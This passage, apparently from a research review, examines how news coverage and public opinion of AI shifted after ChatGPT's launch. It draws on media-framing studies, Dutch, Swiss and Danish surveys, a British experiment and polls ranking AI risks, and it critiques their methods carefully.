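Executives, politicians and other leaders appeared more often. The Leadership frame grew from 0.6% to 1.1% of all frames. The Statement frame, which covers anyone saying or writing something, grew from 2.5% to 3.5%. Ryazanov and colleagues take this as a sign that journalists were quoting experts and leaders more, though part of the increase came from articles that reported what ChatGPT had "said".

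The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger also rose, from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 377 after it. There would still have been about 317 a month if the share had stayed at 37.7%, so the number rose mainly because the news covered AI far more.

The type of danger also changed. Warnings tripled as a share of all frames, and the frame for risky situations nearly doubled, while the frames for catastrophes, killing and weapons showed no significant change. The proportion of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%. Two of the researchers read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier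 sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the rise came from specific uses of AI, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Threats with no clear account of what might go wrong roughly doubled to about 30% of the sentences.

In 18% of the warnings, "AI" described the speaker, as it would in "AI experts warn", so some of the alarm probably came from people in the field. This fits the rival explanation that public fear of AI comes more from such warnings than from ChatGPT itself. But the two causes are hard to separate, because ChatGPT had made those people newsworthy.

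The frames are some evidence that journalists distinguished ChatGPT from AI in general, even while writing mostly about ChatGPT. They usually presented ChatGPT as something that people talk to and get answers from, but they presented AI in a wider range of roles. Only three of the ten most common roles were the same for both. Similarly, when Pew Research Center asked Americans about AI, many thought of something other than a chatbot.

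Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused these changes. Their "before" period was unusual, because several image generators came out in the summer of 2022. Over a fifth of the pre-launch sentences that describe AI as thinking or speaking came from one newspaper cliché, a picture of what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) covers the same twelve months but looks only at headlines, in ten newspapers from Britain, the United States, Spain, France and Germany. The number of AI headlines rose from 273 to 1,409. The study's index of "AI anxiety" combines nine features of a headline, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence and whether it does something human. The index rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national ones. Regional newspapers that had hardly covered AI before may have had fewer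 journalists who understood it, but their sparse earlier coverage also makes their starting figures unreliable. The Manchester Evening News ran 27 times as many AI headlines after the launch, so its earlier score can be based on only a few.

### Disagreement about hype

In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Bareis argues that technology leaders and a media frenzy hyped chatbots like ChatGPT into being. The paper draws on company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent figures, and New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis finds that companies presented language models as sources of knowledge, while journalists portrayed technology giants as locked in battle and panicked over the chatbots' eerie behaviour. The accounts also included talk of apocalypse or salvation. According to Bareis, such accounts strongly influence non-specialists.

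Vicsek and colleagues found very little hype about AI in 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, but the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of these articles, 46% emphasised AI's benefits and 37% its drawbacks. Most contained no grand promises, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than the promises. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and few mentioned a threat to humanity. The study can't refute claims that hype began in November 2022, but it is a useful baseline, so any flood of predictions in these newspapers in 2023 about the end of work or of humanity would have been new.

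The two studies also define hype differently. Vicsek and colleagues require both rising coverage and very optimistic claims, while Bareis includes prophecies of doom. Bareis would count an executive's warning in the New York Times that AI could wipe out humanity as hype. Vicsek and colleagues would not, though they suggest that later research should study "doomsday hype" too. Bareis set out to explain how the hype worked, so the study doesn't estimate how much coverage avoided hype.

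Larger collections of post-launch articles suggest that the tone was fairly moderate. Zafar's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the first two years. Coverage began with excitement at the novelty and settled into steadier reporting, much of it about education, professional work and governance. The overall tone was cautiously optimistic, though it was more positive in South and East Asia, and Western outlets were more sceptical on regulation. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which covers 703 English-language outlets, also found broad optimism, with more reserve about regulation and security.

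Software that scores tone makes many mistakes. *An Alien in the Newsroom* cites a headline about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women, which even a human reader would struggle to call positive or negative. Mostly positive coverage is still consistent with the rise in warnings that Ryazanov and colleagues found, because frames related to danger made up only 2.2% of all frames after the launch.

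An article's tone depends heavily on whom it quotes. Among the articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 71% of those that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product emphasised its benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Company leaders played a larger role in coverage after ChatGPT's launch, but coverage did not become more positive, perhaps partly because some of these leaders were themselves giving warnings. In May 2023, several heads of AI companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

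### A Dutch panel and 2,056 articles

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers' reactions to ChatGPT followed the news coverage. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT had set off a *moral panic*, a spell of intense and exaggerated public alarm about a supposed threat. In most theories of moral panic, the news drives the alarm, but few researchers had measured news coverage and audience reactions together.

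The team ran a panel study, which surveys the same people several times. Dutch adults first reported how many days a week they usually read each of the main newspapers and news sites. The researchers then asked them four times between January and October 2023 whether they had heard of ChatGPT. Those who had heard of it rated how large its effect on society would be and whether it would make society worse or better. Over the same months, the researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 17 outlets.

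Software translated every sentence that named ChatGPT into English and classified it as positive, neutral or negative. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so it could range from −1 to 1. The software agreed fairly well with a human coder on 100 test sentences (an alpha of 0.78). The researchers then estimated what each person had probably read:

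$$\text{Amount}_{r,t} = \ln \sum_i U_{i,r}\,A_{i,t} \qquad\qquad \text{Tone}_{r,t} = \sum_i U_{i,r}\,A_{i,t}\,S_{i,t}$$

Here *U* is the number of days a week that person *r* reads outlet *i*, *A* is the number of articles about ChatGPT that the outlet published in the four weeks before survey *t*, and *S* is their average tone. For example, a person might read a newspaper five days a week and a news site every day. If the newspaper ran 20 articles with an average tone of −0.2 and the site ran 10 with an average tone of 0.1, the amount is ln(5 × 20 + 7 × 10), or about 5.1. The tone is 5 × 20 × (−0.2) + 7 × 10 × 0.1 = −13, so this person's news about ChatGPT was negative on balance.

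| Survey in 2023 | People | Had heard of ChatGPT | Expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Direction of the effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

People learned of ChatGPT very quickly, and the news seems to have helped. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure to ChatGPT news (one standard deviation above average) would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). This is roughly what agenda-setting theory would predict.

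Neither news coverage of ChatGPT nor readers' views showed signs of panic. Coverage grew at first and then declined, its overall tone showed no trend, and the share of negative sentences fell. Readers on average thought ChatGPT would make society slightly worse, but their views were about the same in autumn as in winter.

The tone of people's usual news did not measurably affect their opinions either. The researchers compared each person's answers with their previous answers, which reduces the risk that people who already disliked ChatGPT had chosen newspapers that covered it negatively. Exposure to negative sentences changed opinions of ChatGPT's effect by −0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.09 to 0.07), and exposure to positive sentences changed them by 0.04 (about −0.02 to 0.10). The result rules out a large influence, at least as the researchers measured exposure,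 but not a small one.

### What the Dutch study could have missed

Dubèl and colleagues asked about reading habits only once and don't know which articles anyone opened. A daily reader who looks only at the sports pages counts as heavily exposed to news about ChatGPT. Errors like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is. But the measure was accurate enough to detect a link between exposure and awareness, so a strong effect of tone should probably have appeared.

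The study also covers only part of what people heard about ChatGPT. The researchers asked how often people watched television news or used YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, but didn't analyse what these sources said about it. Their tone score excludes sentences that don't name ChatGPT, so a warning that AI threatens humanity would often not count.

The surveys also began too late to show how most of the panel first reacted to ChatGPT, since more than half had heard of it by the first of the four. Ryazanov and colleagues found the shift in English-language news by comparing coverage from before and after the launch, but the Dutch articles all come from after it. The researchers' estimates of how opinion changed depend on each person's previous answer, so they begin with the spring survey. They therefore leave out the change from winter to spring, when the average opinion became more negative and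 people expected a larger effect on society. This was the only period that looked like the start of a panic. But the averages include only people who had heard of ChatGPT, and this group grew from 56% to 73% of the panel, so part of the change may have come from newcomers with gloomier views.

The sample was not random, and members of an online panel may be keener on technology than other people. Some may also have learned of ChatGPT from the repeated survey questions. The main limitation, which Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge, is that Dutch coverage was never alarmist, so the study can't show whether alarming coverage alarms people. A panel that was already running in September 2026, when public concern jumped after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, would provide a better test.

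### Extinction headlines and everyday harms

Critics of the warnings about human extinction worry that news stories about it could make people less concerned about discrimination, false information and job losses. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call the critics' prediction the distraction hypothesis and test it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

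The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about catastrophic risks of AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers based the headlines on real ones and used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in subject matter. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

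The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few could look true by chance.

| What people rated | February 2024 (N = 3,000) | May 2024 (N = 3,000) | June 2024 (N = 4,800) |
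|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | +0.28* (scale of 1–5) | not asked | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI can cause present harms | +0.18* (1–5) | not asked | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Present harms are likely | not asked | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Present harms would be serious | not asked | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, the figures for those harms would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is significant after correction. The one negative figure, −0.42, just missed significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants in June also considered present harms more likely than catastrophes, and thought AI more capable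 of causing present harms.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

In the experiments, headlines changed what people believed about AI, but the Dutch panel showed no such effect from ordinary news. One likely reason is that participants in the experiments answered immediately after reading five headlines with the same message, whereas Dutch readers saw a mixture of articles over several weeks and could forget most of them. The participants in the experiments also answered questions about AI in general, not about ChatGPT.

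People may also change their beliefs without acting on them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to keep people engaged, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern about AI grows more when messages deal with matters closer to people's lives, such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

Warnings about extinction could still distract institutions from present harms, even if they don't distract readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide which one they will work on.

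## How opinions of AI moved after ChatGPT arrived

The Dutch panel began after ChatGPT's launch, so it has no record of what its members thought of AI before. Researchers in Switzerland and Denmark happened to survey people about AI in 2022, before the launch, and did so again in 2023 and 2024. In both countries, opinion of AI had become less favourable. It is much harder to tell how much of that change ChatGPT caused.

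### Why the launch is hard to study

To know how ChatGPT changed someone's opinion, researchers would need to compare that person with the same person in a world where OpenAI never released it. Since they can't, they usually look for a similar group that the event did not reach. When one region changes a law, for example, they can compare it with a neighbouring region that did not. ChatGPT left no such group, because people in most countries could use it from the first day and people who never used it still heard about it. Even in China, which blocks ChatGPT, people read about it, and Chinese companies soon released their own chatbots.

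People chose whether to use ChatGPT, so users probably differed from non-users beforehand. Other AI news also arrived at about the same time. Image generators became popular in the summer of 2022, Microsoft and Google released chatbots in early 2023, and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI that May. A survey from July 2023 reflects the combined effect of ChatGPT and these other events.

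A *repeated cross-section* puts the same questions to different samples at different dates. If the samples are comparable, it shows how far the population's opinion moved, but not which people changed their minds or why. In a panel study like the Dutch one, researchers can compare people who gave the same answer at the start and see whether those who then tried ChatGPT ended up with different opinions from those who didn't. But the people who tried it may have been warming to AI anyway.

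In an experiment, researchers choose at random who uses ChatGPT. The groups should then be alike in everything else, so any clear difference in opinion afterwards comes from using it. However, this measures the effect of a session with ChatGPT, which is much narrower than the effect of its launch. The launch also led to two years of headlines and conversations with colleagues, which researchers can't assign at random.

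### Two samples in Switzerland

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. They weighted both samples to match the population on age, sex, language, education and politics. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions.

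On average across the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The share who found AI unacceptable to any degree rose less, from 47% to 52%, and the average answer on the five-point scale fell from about 2.8 to 2.6.

People also wanted more human control. The share who thought a human should decide without AI rose from 18% to 26%, while support for letting AI decide and a human check fell by about half as much. Support for letting a human decide with advice from AI barely changed, and at 41% it was still the most popular option in 2023.

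The caption to the paper's main chart says that acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios, but the text says five. The text may be mistaken, since five is also the number of scenarios in which demand for human control rose significantly. Either way, acceptance fell significantly in most of the scenarios but not all.

The seven decisions were identifying fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. People would not typically give any of these to a chatbot. The researchers told everyone that AI meant software that learns from data to make decisions or predictions. Their examples included Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and they asked people to disregard fictional machines such as HAL 9000. If ChatGPT caused the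 cooling, it affected opinions of kinds of AI that have little in common with it.

Baumann and colleagues suggest that the public's idea of AI may have changed between the surveys. This is possible, since people who think of a chatbot when they hear "AI" might reasonably object to one deciding who leaves prison. The researchers acknowledge that their definition may not have given everyone the same picture, and they did not ask respondents what they were imagining.

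Opinion changed unevenly. The table shows the average acceptance of AI for medical diagnosis, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable).

| Group | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 2.97 | 2.92 | −0.05 |
| Lowest education group | 2.68 | 2.40 | −0.28 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 | −0.14 |
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 | −0.25 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 | −0.13 |
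| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 | −0.42 |

French and German speakers also moved further apart on who should decide whether to stop a patient's therapy. The share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers and from 28% to 32% among German speakers. ChatGPT was equally available to both groups, so its arrival alone cannot explain the difference. Baumann and colleagues suspect that French-language and German-language media presented AI differently. They found that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled, but they did not analyse what the articles said. In the Dutch panel, the tone of the news had no measurable effect on opinions of ChatGPT.

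By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT and fewer than 4% had never heard of it. The main regressions don't include ChatGPT use, so they can't show whether users and non-users differed. Two surveys also can't show whether acceptance was already falling before November 2022. Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults are more helpful on timing. The share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. At least in the United States, concern was stable before the launch and rose sharply in the months after it.

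### The same people in Denmark

*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) followed 5,899 people in central Denmark. The idea came from patients at a diabetes clinic in Aarhus, some of whom said that trying ChatGPT had changed their minds about AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT launched, participants said whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed its risks. In 2024 they answered again, and one in five said they had used ChatGPT.

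The sample as a whole became more sceptical. The share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%.

The study's main result is that, among the 2,236 people who were unsure in 2022, those who went on to try ChatGPT were more likely to decide that AI's benefits were greater. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, ChatGPT users' odds of moving from "don't know" to "benefits", rather than staying at "don't know", were an estimated 3.21 times those of non-users (95% confidence interval 2.34 to 4.40).

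Of the 226 unsure people who tried ChatGPT, 65 (29%) moved to "benefits", compared with 272 of the 2,010 who did not try it (14%). Users were therefore about twice as likely to make this move, not three times as likely. The odds ratio is higher partly because it leaves out people who moved to other answers, and partly because of the adjustments.

The picture changes when everyone is included, whatever they thought in 2022.

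| Benefits or risks of AI in healthcare | Tried ChatGPT by 2024 (N = 1,195): 2022 | 2024 | Change, in points | Had not tried it (N = 4,704): 2022 | 2024 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 61.5% | 55.7% | −5.8 | 35.1% | 29.3% | −5.8 |
| About equal | 16.9% | 19.9% | +3.0 | 18.7% | 19.0% | +0.3 |
| Risks greater | 2.7% | 7.2% | +4.5 | 3.5% | 6.6% | +3.1 |
| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | −1.7 | 42.7% | 45.1% | +2.4 |

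In 2024, ChatGPT users were 26 points more likely than non-users to see mainly benefits from AI in healthcare. The gap between the same two groups was just as large in 2022, before any of them could have used ChatGPT. The people who tried ChatGPT were those who already liked the idea of AI in healthcare. A survey taken only in 2024 would have made it look as if ChatGPT had greatly changed their opinions.

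Economists often handle this problem with a method called *difference in differences*, which subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users:

$$(55.7 - 61.5) - (29.3 - 35.1) = -5.8 - (-5.8) = 0$$

On this calculation, trying ChatGPT had no net effect on how many people saw mainly benefits. Isaksen and colleagues say opinion cooled less among users, but the share seeing mainly benefits fell by the same number of percentage points in both groups. The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT, which may be wrong because users started out much more favourable and so had further to fall.

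ChatGPT users were twice as likely as others to move from unsure to favourable, but their overall opinion of AI still fell as much as everyone else's because few of them had been unsure. Far more, 735, had been favourable, and 215 of these changed their answer. The comparison is also affected by *Lord's paradox*, named after the psychologist Frederic Lord. Some survey answers are almost accidental, so a person who generally likes AI may tick "don't know" one day and "benefits" the next. By the second survey, such people tend to drift back towards their group's usual answer, which was favourable among future ChatGPT users. Some of the 29% would therefore probably have become favourable anyway.

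There is better evidence that using ChatGPT reduces uncertainty. The share answering "don't know" fell slightly among users and rose among non-users, a fall of about four points relative to non-users. By the same calculation, the people who became less uncertain mostly moved to "about equal", and a few to "risks greater". In the researchers' unweighted analysis, unsure people who tried ChatGPT were also more likely to move towards seeing mainly risks (odds ratio 2.35), but this effect was weaker and not statistically significant in their main analysis (1.40). Trying ChatGPT seems to have helped people form an opinion, though not always a favourable one.

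The study has other weaknesses. Participants were 65 on average and about half had diabetes, because the original survey recruited people with the disease and a comparison group. Only 14% of the people first invited agreed to take part in further studies. The researchers weighted their main analysis to correct for such differences, but they had no information on what participants had read about AI or which other AI tools they used. Education mattered more than ChatGPT. Among unsure people, those with more than 15 years of education had eight times the odds of moving to "benefits" as those with fewer than ten. Curiosity or confidence with technology could plausibly matter as much, but the researchers measured neither. Only 13% of the ChatGPT users said they used it often, so being a "user" often meant very little use.

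### Three tasks in Britain

People who choose to use ChatGPT may already differ from those who don't, so one experiment assigned its use at random. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. They randomly assigned 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three short work tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. The tasks were to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated text. Everyone then answered questions about their jobs, AI and social policy.

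People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect to lose their job to technology or to a person with better technical skills. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that people like them would benefit from AI and that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. These results contradicted the researchers' preregistered predictions that users would worry more about their jobs and think worse of AI.

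Half an hour with ChatGPT reduced one safety demand, limits on the technology, but increased demand for help for workers. Support for government-funded training rose clearly. Support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs rose only slightly, and the evidence for those increases is less certain. *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), the journal version, emphasises the increase in support for policies that help people back into work.

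Haslberger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing worry about oneself from worry about society. Someone who finds ChatGPT useful may expect to do well personally and still think that other workers will need support. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing results that contradicted their predictions, so it needs a separate test. Their data fit it only partly. When participants wrote in their own words about AI and the labour market, those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and retraining, and slightly more about what AI still can't do.

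The averages also combine some effects that went in opposite directions. Among people without a university degree, the share who feared losing their job to someone with better technical skills was 6% in the group that didn't use ChatGPT and 14% in the group that did. Among women, it was 13% in the group that didn't use ChatGPT and 7% in the group that did. The entire increase in support for training came from men. Differences between small groups like these can easily arise by chance, but an average effect of zero doesn't mean that nobody felt threatened.

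The researchers chose tasks that would show off what ChatGPT can do, and most users rated it as useful. The result might have been different with harder tasks on which it made obvious mistakes. All participants already had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it, so the experiment can't show how complete newcomers would react. It also measured opinions minutes after the tasks. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the study, notes that personal worry about jobs may increase as AI improves and more companies adopt it.

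### Warmer users and a cooler public

The British users became more positive about AI, while the Swiss and Danish publics became less so. These results don't conflict, because a country's average opinion depends on much more than its residents' own use of ChatGPT. As a rough estimate, if 45% of adults had tried ChatGPT, as in the Swiss survey, and trying it made each of them 8 points less likely to want limits on AI, as in the British experiment, use alone would reduce national demand for limits by 3.6 points, even if the effect never wore off. News, warnings and conversations also reach non-users, so they could outweigh this effect by raising demand for limits by only 4 points across the whole population.

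Selection explains much of the difference between users and non-users, and in Denmark it explains all of the 26-point gap. The British experiment shows that use itself also changes opinions, at least for an hour. The Danish result suggests that over two years this effect either fades or is obscured by other influences. The effect may also not extend to healthcare, which the Danish researchers asked about.

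Swiss respondents already had opinions about AI making decisions, and those opinions became more negative. Uncertainty can't explain the change, because hardly anyone answered "I don't know" in either year (2% and then 1%), and the share choosing the neutral answer stayed at about 15%.

This leaves *spillover*, in which a chatbot changes opinions of unrelated kinds of AI. The British experiment is the strongest evidence for it, because people used only ChatGPT and then thought better of AI in general. The Corion experiments found a similar but modest effect from descriptions of an imaginary assistant. Spillover to more distant uses of AI seems weaker. In Denmark the net effect on opinions of healthcare AI was about zero, and in Switzerland opinion of AI decisions moved in the opposite direction. But the British, Danish and Swiss studies also differ in date and method, so comparing them can't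 show whether the type of AI explains the different results. A better test would randomly assign people to use ChatGPT and then ask them about the seven decisions in the Swiss study.

Such a test should also allow for negative spillover, since someone who has seen ChatGPT invent a source might well be less willing to let any software decide on a loan. Baumann and colleagues think that news about such mistakes contributed to the Swiss results. But noticing AI's limits doesn't have to make people hostile to it. The British participants who used ChatGPT wrote more about AI's limits and still became more positive about it.

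Later American surveys also suggest that ChatGPT's launch did not have a single, lasting effect on opinion. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The fall is hard to explain if the launch permanently turned people against AI, and the rise is hard to explain if using chatbots steadily won people over, since far more people were using them by 2026. The rise was largest among adults under 30, who use ChatGPT the most.

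In a separate survey of people aged 14 to 29, Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that use of AI had stayed largely stable over the past year, with just over half using it daily or weekly. Over the same period, the share who said AI excited them fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who said it made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Because their use changed little, it can't explain much of this shift. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suspects that the anger comes from worsening prospects for entry-level workers, and notes that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest.

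## Which risks people put first and what they ask for

People can be angry about AI because of a lost job, a faked video or a warning about extinction, and each leads them to ask for a different kind of protection. ChatGPT may influence which of these risks people think of by changing *risk salience* (how readily a risk comes to mind, not how likely or severe it is). If ChatGPT has had a strong influence, we would expect people to worry most about what can go wrong in a chat, such as false answers, leaked secrets and emotional dependence.

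### Fake content, jobs and privacy

In Pew Research Center's survey of February 2026, 40% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives (31% negative, 23% positive). Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Most (71%) also expected it to make their personal information less secure. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found at about the same time that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. People were more optimistic about medical research, which 57% expected AI to help.

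Most Americans also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. The share was 71% in June 2026, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*. Workers are less likely to worry about their own jobs. Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI.

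The most detailed ranking comes from *The AI Trust Report* by the polling company Morning Consult (Laughlin, 2026), which gives the share of 1,048 American adults who agreed in May with each of 16 criticisms of AI companies. The table lists nine of the criticisms and adds a judgement of whether users could notice each problem in their own chats.

| Criticism of AI companies or their products | Agree | Noticeable in one's own chats? |
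|---|---|---|
| People have used the products to spread misinformation or fake content | 39% | Rarely |
| The products threaten people's jobs | 38% | No |
| The companies collect and misuse personal data | 33% | Partly, since users know what they typed |
| The companies threaten creative industries | 32% | No |
| People are developing unhealthy relationships with the products | 31% | Yes |
| The products serve, or will serve, mass surveillance | 30% | No |
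| The companies waste electricity and water | 29% | No |
| The products threaten the broader economy | 20% | No |
| The products may well end human civilisation | 20% | No |

The two leading criticisms concern what other people do with AI and what employers might do with it, which suggests that people don't worry most about what they see in a chat. Unhealthy relationships, the criticism most clearly about conversation, drew about as much agreement as mass surveillance. The least popular criticisms also concern things people can't see in a chat, but so does the threat to jobs. The threat to "the broader economy" drew barely half as much agreement as the threat to jobs, although the two overlap considerably. People may agree more readily when they can picture a particular person being harmed.

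Even the worry about dependence seems to come mostly from outside people's own experience. Pew Research Center found that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, far fewer than the 31% who told Morning Consult that people were forming unhealthy relationships with AI. Users are also fairly content with what chatbots do for them. In the Pew survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. On relationships, 6% said chatbots help, 7% said they hurt, and 35% said they do neither.

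However, the ranking depends on the list of risks and the type of question. Morning Consult's 16 criticisms leave out wrong answers, probably the problem users encounter most often, and AI that helps to build more powerful AI, which users never encounter. When Morning Consult asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on 11 areas of life over five years, privacy came out worst, followed by democracy and children. "Job opportunities for people like you" came sixth, although the threat to jobs had come second among the criticisms.

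### The same worries before ChatGPT

If ChatGPT had set this order of concerns, it should have been different before November 2022. This is hard to check because pollsters have seldom repeated the same questions about AI over many years, as Our World in Data points out. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, also lists the lack of good tracking studies among the field's main gaps.

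The best early comparison is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. Respondents rated how important it was to manage each of 13 problems with AI, and how likely each was to affect people within ten years. The four that ranked highest were surveillance, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks and data privacy. Making sure that AI systems share human values ranked lower. Demand for oversight was already high, with 82% agreeing that robots and AI need careful management.

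At that time, AI worried people less than most other world problems. *Appendix C*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's data supplement to Zhang and Dafoe's report, shows that respondents on average put the likelihood of "harmful consequences of AI" at 45%, compared with 68% for cyberattacks and 69% for natural disasters. They also expected cyberattacks and natural disasters to do more damage.

Privacy and fake content therefore led the list four years before ChatGPT, although the 2018 survey used different questions from Morning Consult's. Social media is the obvious source of these concerns. In 2018 there was heavy news coverage of false stories on Facebook and of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

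A YouGov poll from early 2026 supports this explanation. It covered technology in general rather than AI, and people's concerns came in much the same order as they do for AI. Among Americans, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Some respondents may have had AI in mind anyway, but the order seems to reflect how people feel about digital technology, and they probably carry those feelings over to AI.

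### Users, non-users and other countries

If contact with ChatGPT decides what people fear, heavy AI users should worry differently from everyone else. They do worry less in some surveys, but Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were still worried about AI. Anthropic's survey of late 2025 found that daily users supported government involvement about as much as other people did.

People's expectations of AI seem to matter more than their use of it. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect said the government had done too little to regulate it. Even among the few who expected a very positive effect, 43% said the same.

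Surveys disagree about whether younger or older people worry more about AI. Adults under 30 use ChatGPT the most, and in Pew Research Center's survey they were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, against 37% of those aged 50 and over). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a US organisation that polls on AI policy, found the reverse. Only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those aged 65 and over. The difference may be partly because Pew asked about the next 20 years, most of which older respondents may not expect to see. The samples also differed, because Pew recruits its panel at random while the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up for online surveys. Given this conflict, neither survey alone is good evidence that using ChatGPT causes or prevents worry.

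Trust in ChatGPT varies widely between countries. Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. ChatGPT's score was 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. It was rising in most of the countries tracked and falling in the United States, Canada and Australia. People in all these countries use roughly the same product with the same persona, so the persona can't explain differences this large. Online samples in poorer countries tend to over-represent educated city dwellers, and some populations give more favourable answers to any survey, but neither seems likely to explain a gap of 60 points. Local news, politics and hopes for the economy are more likely explanations.

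### What September 2026 changed

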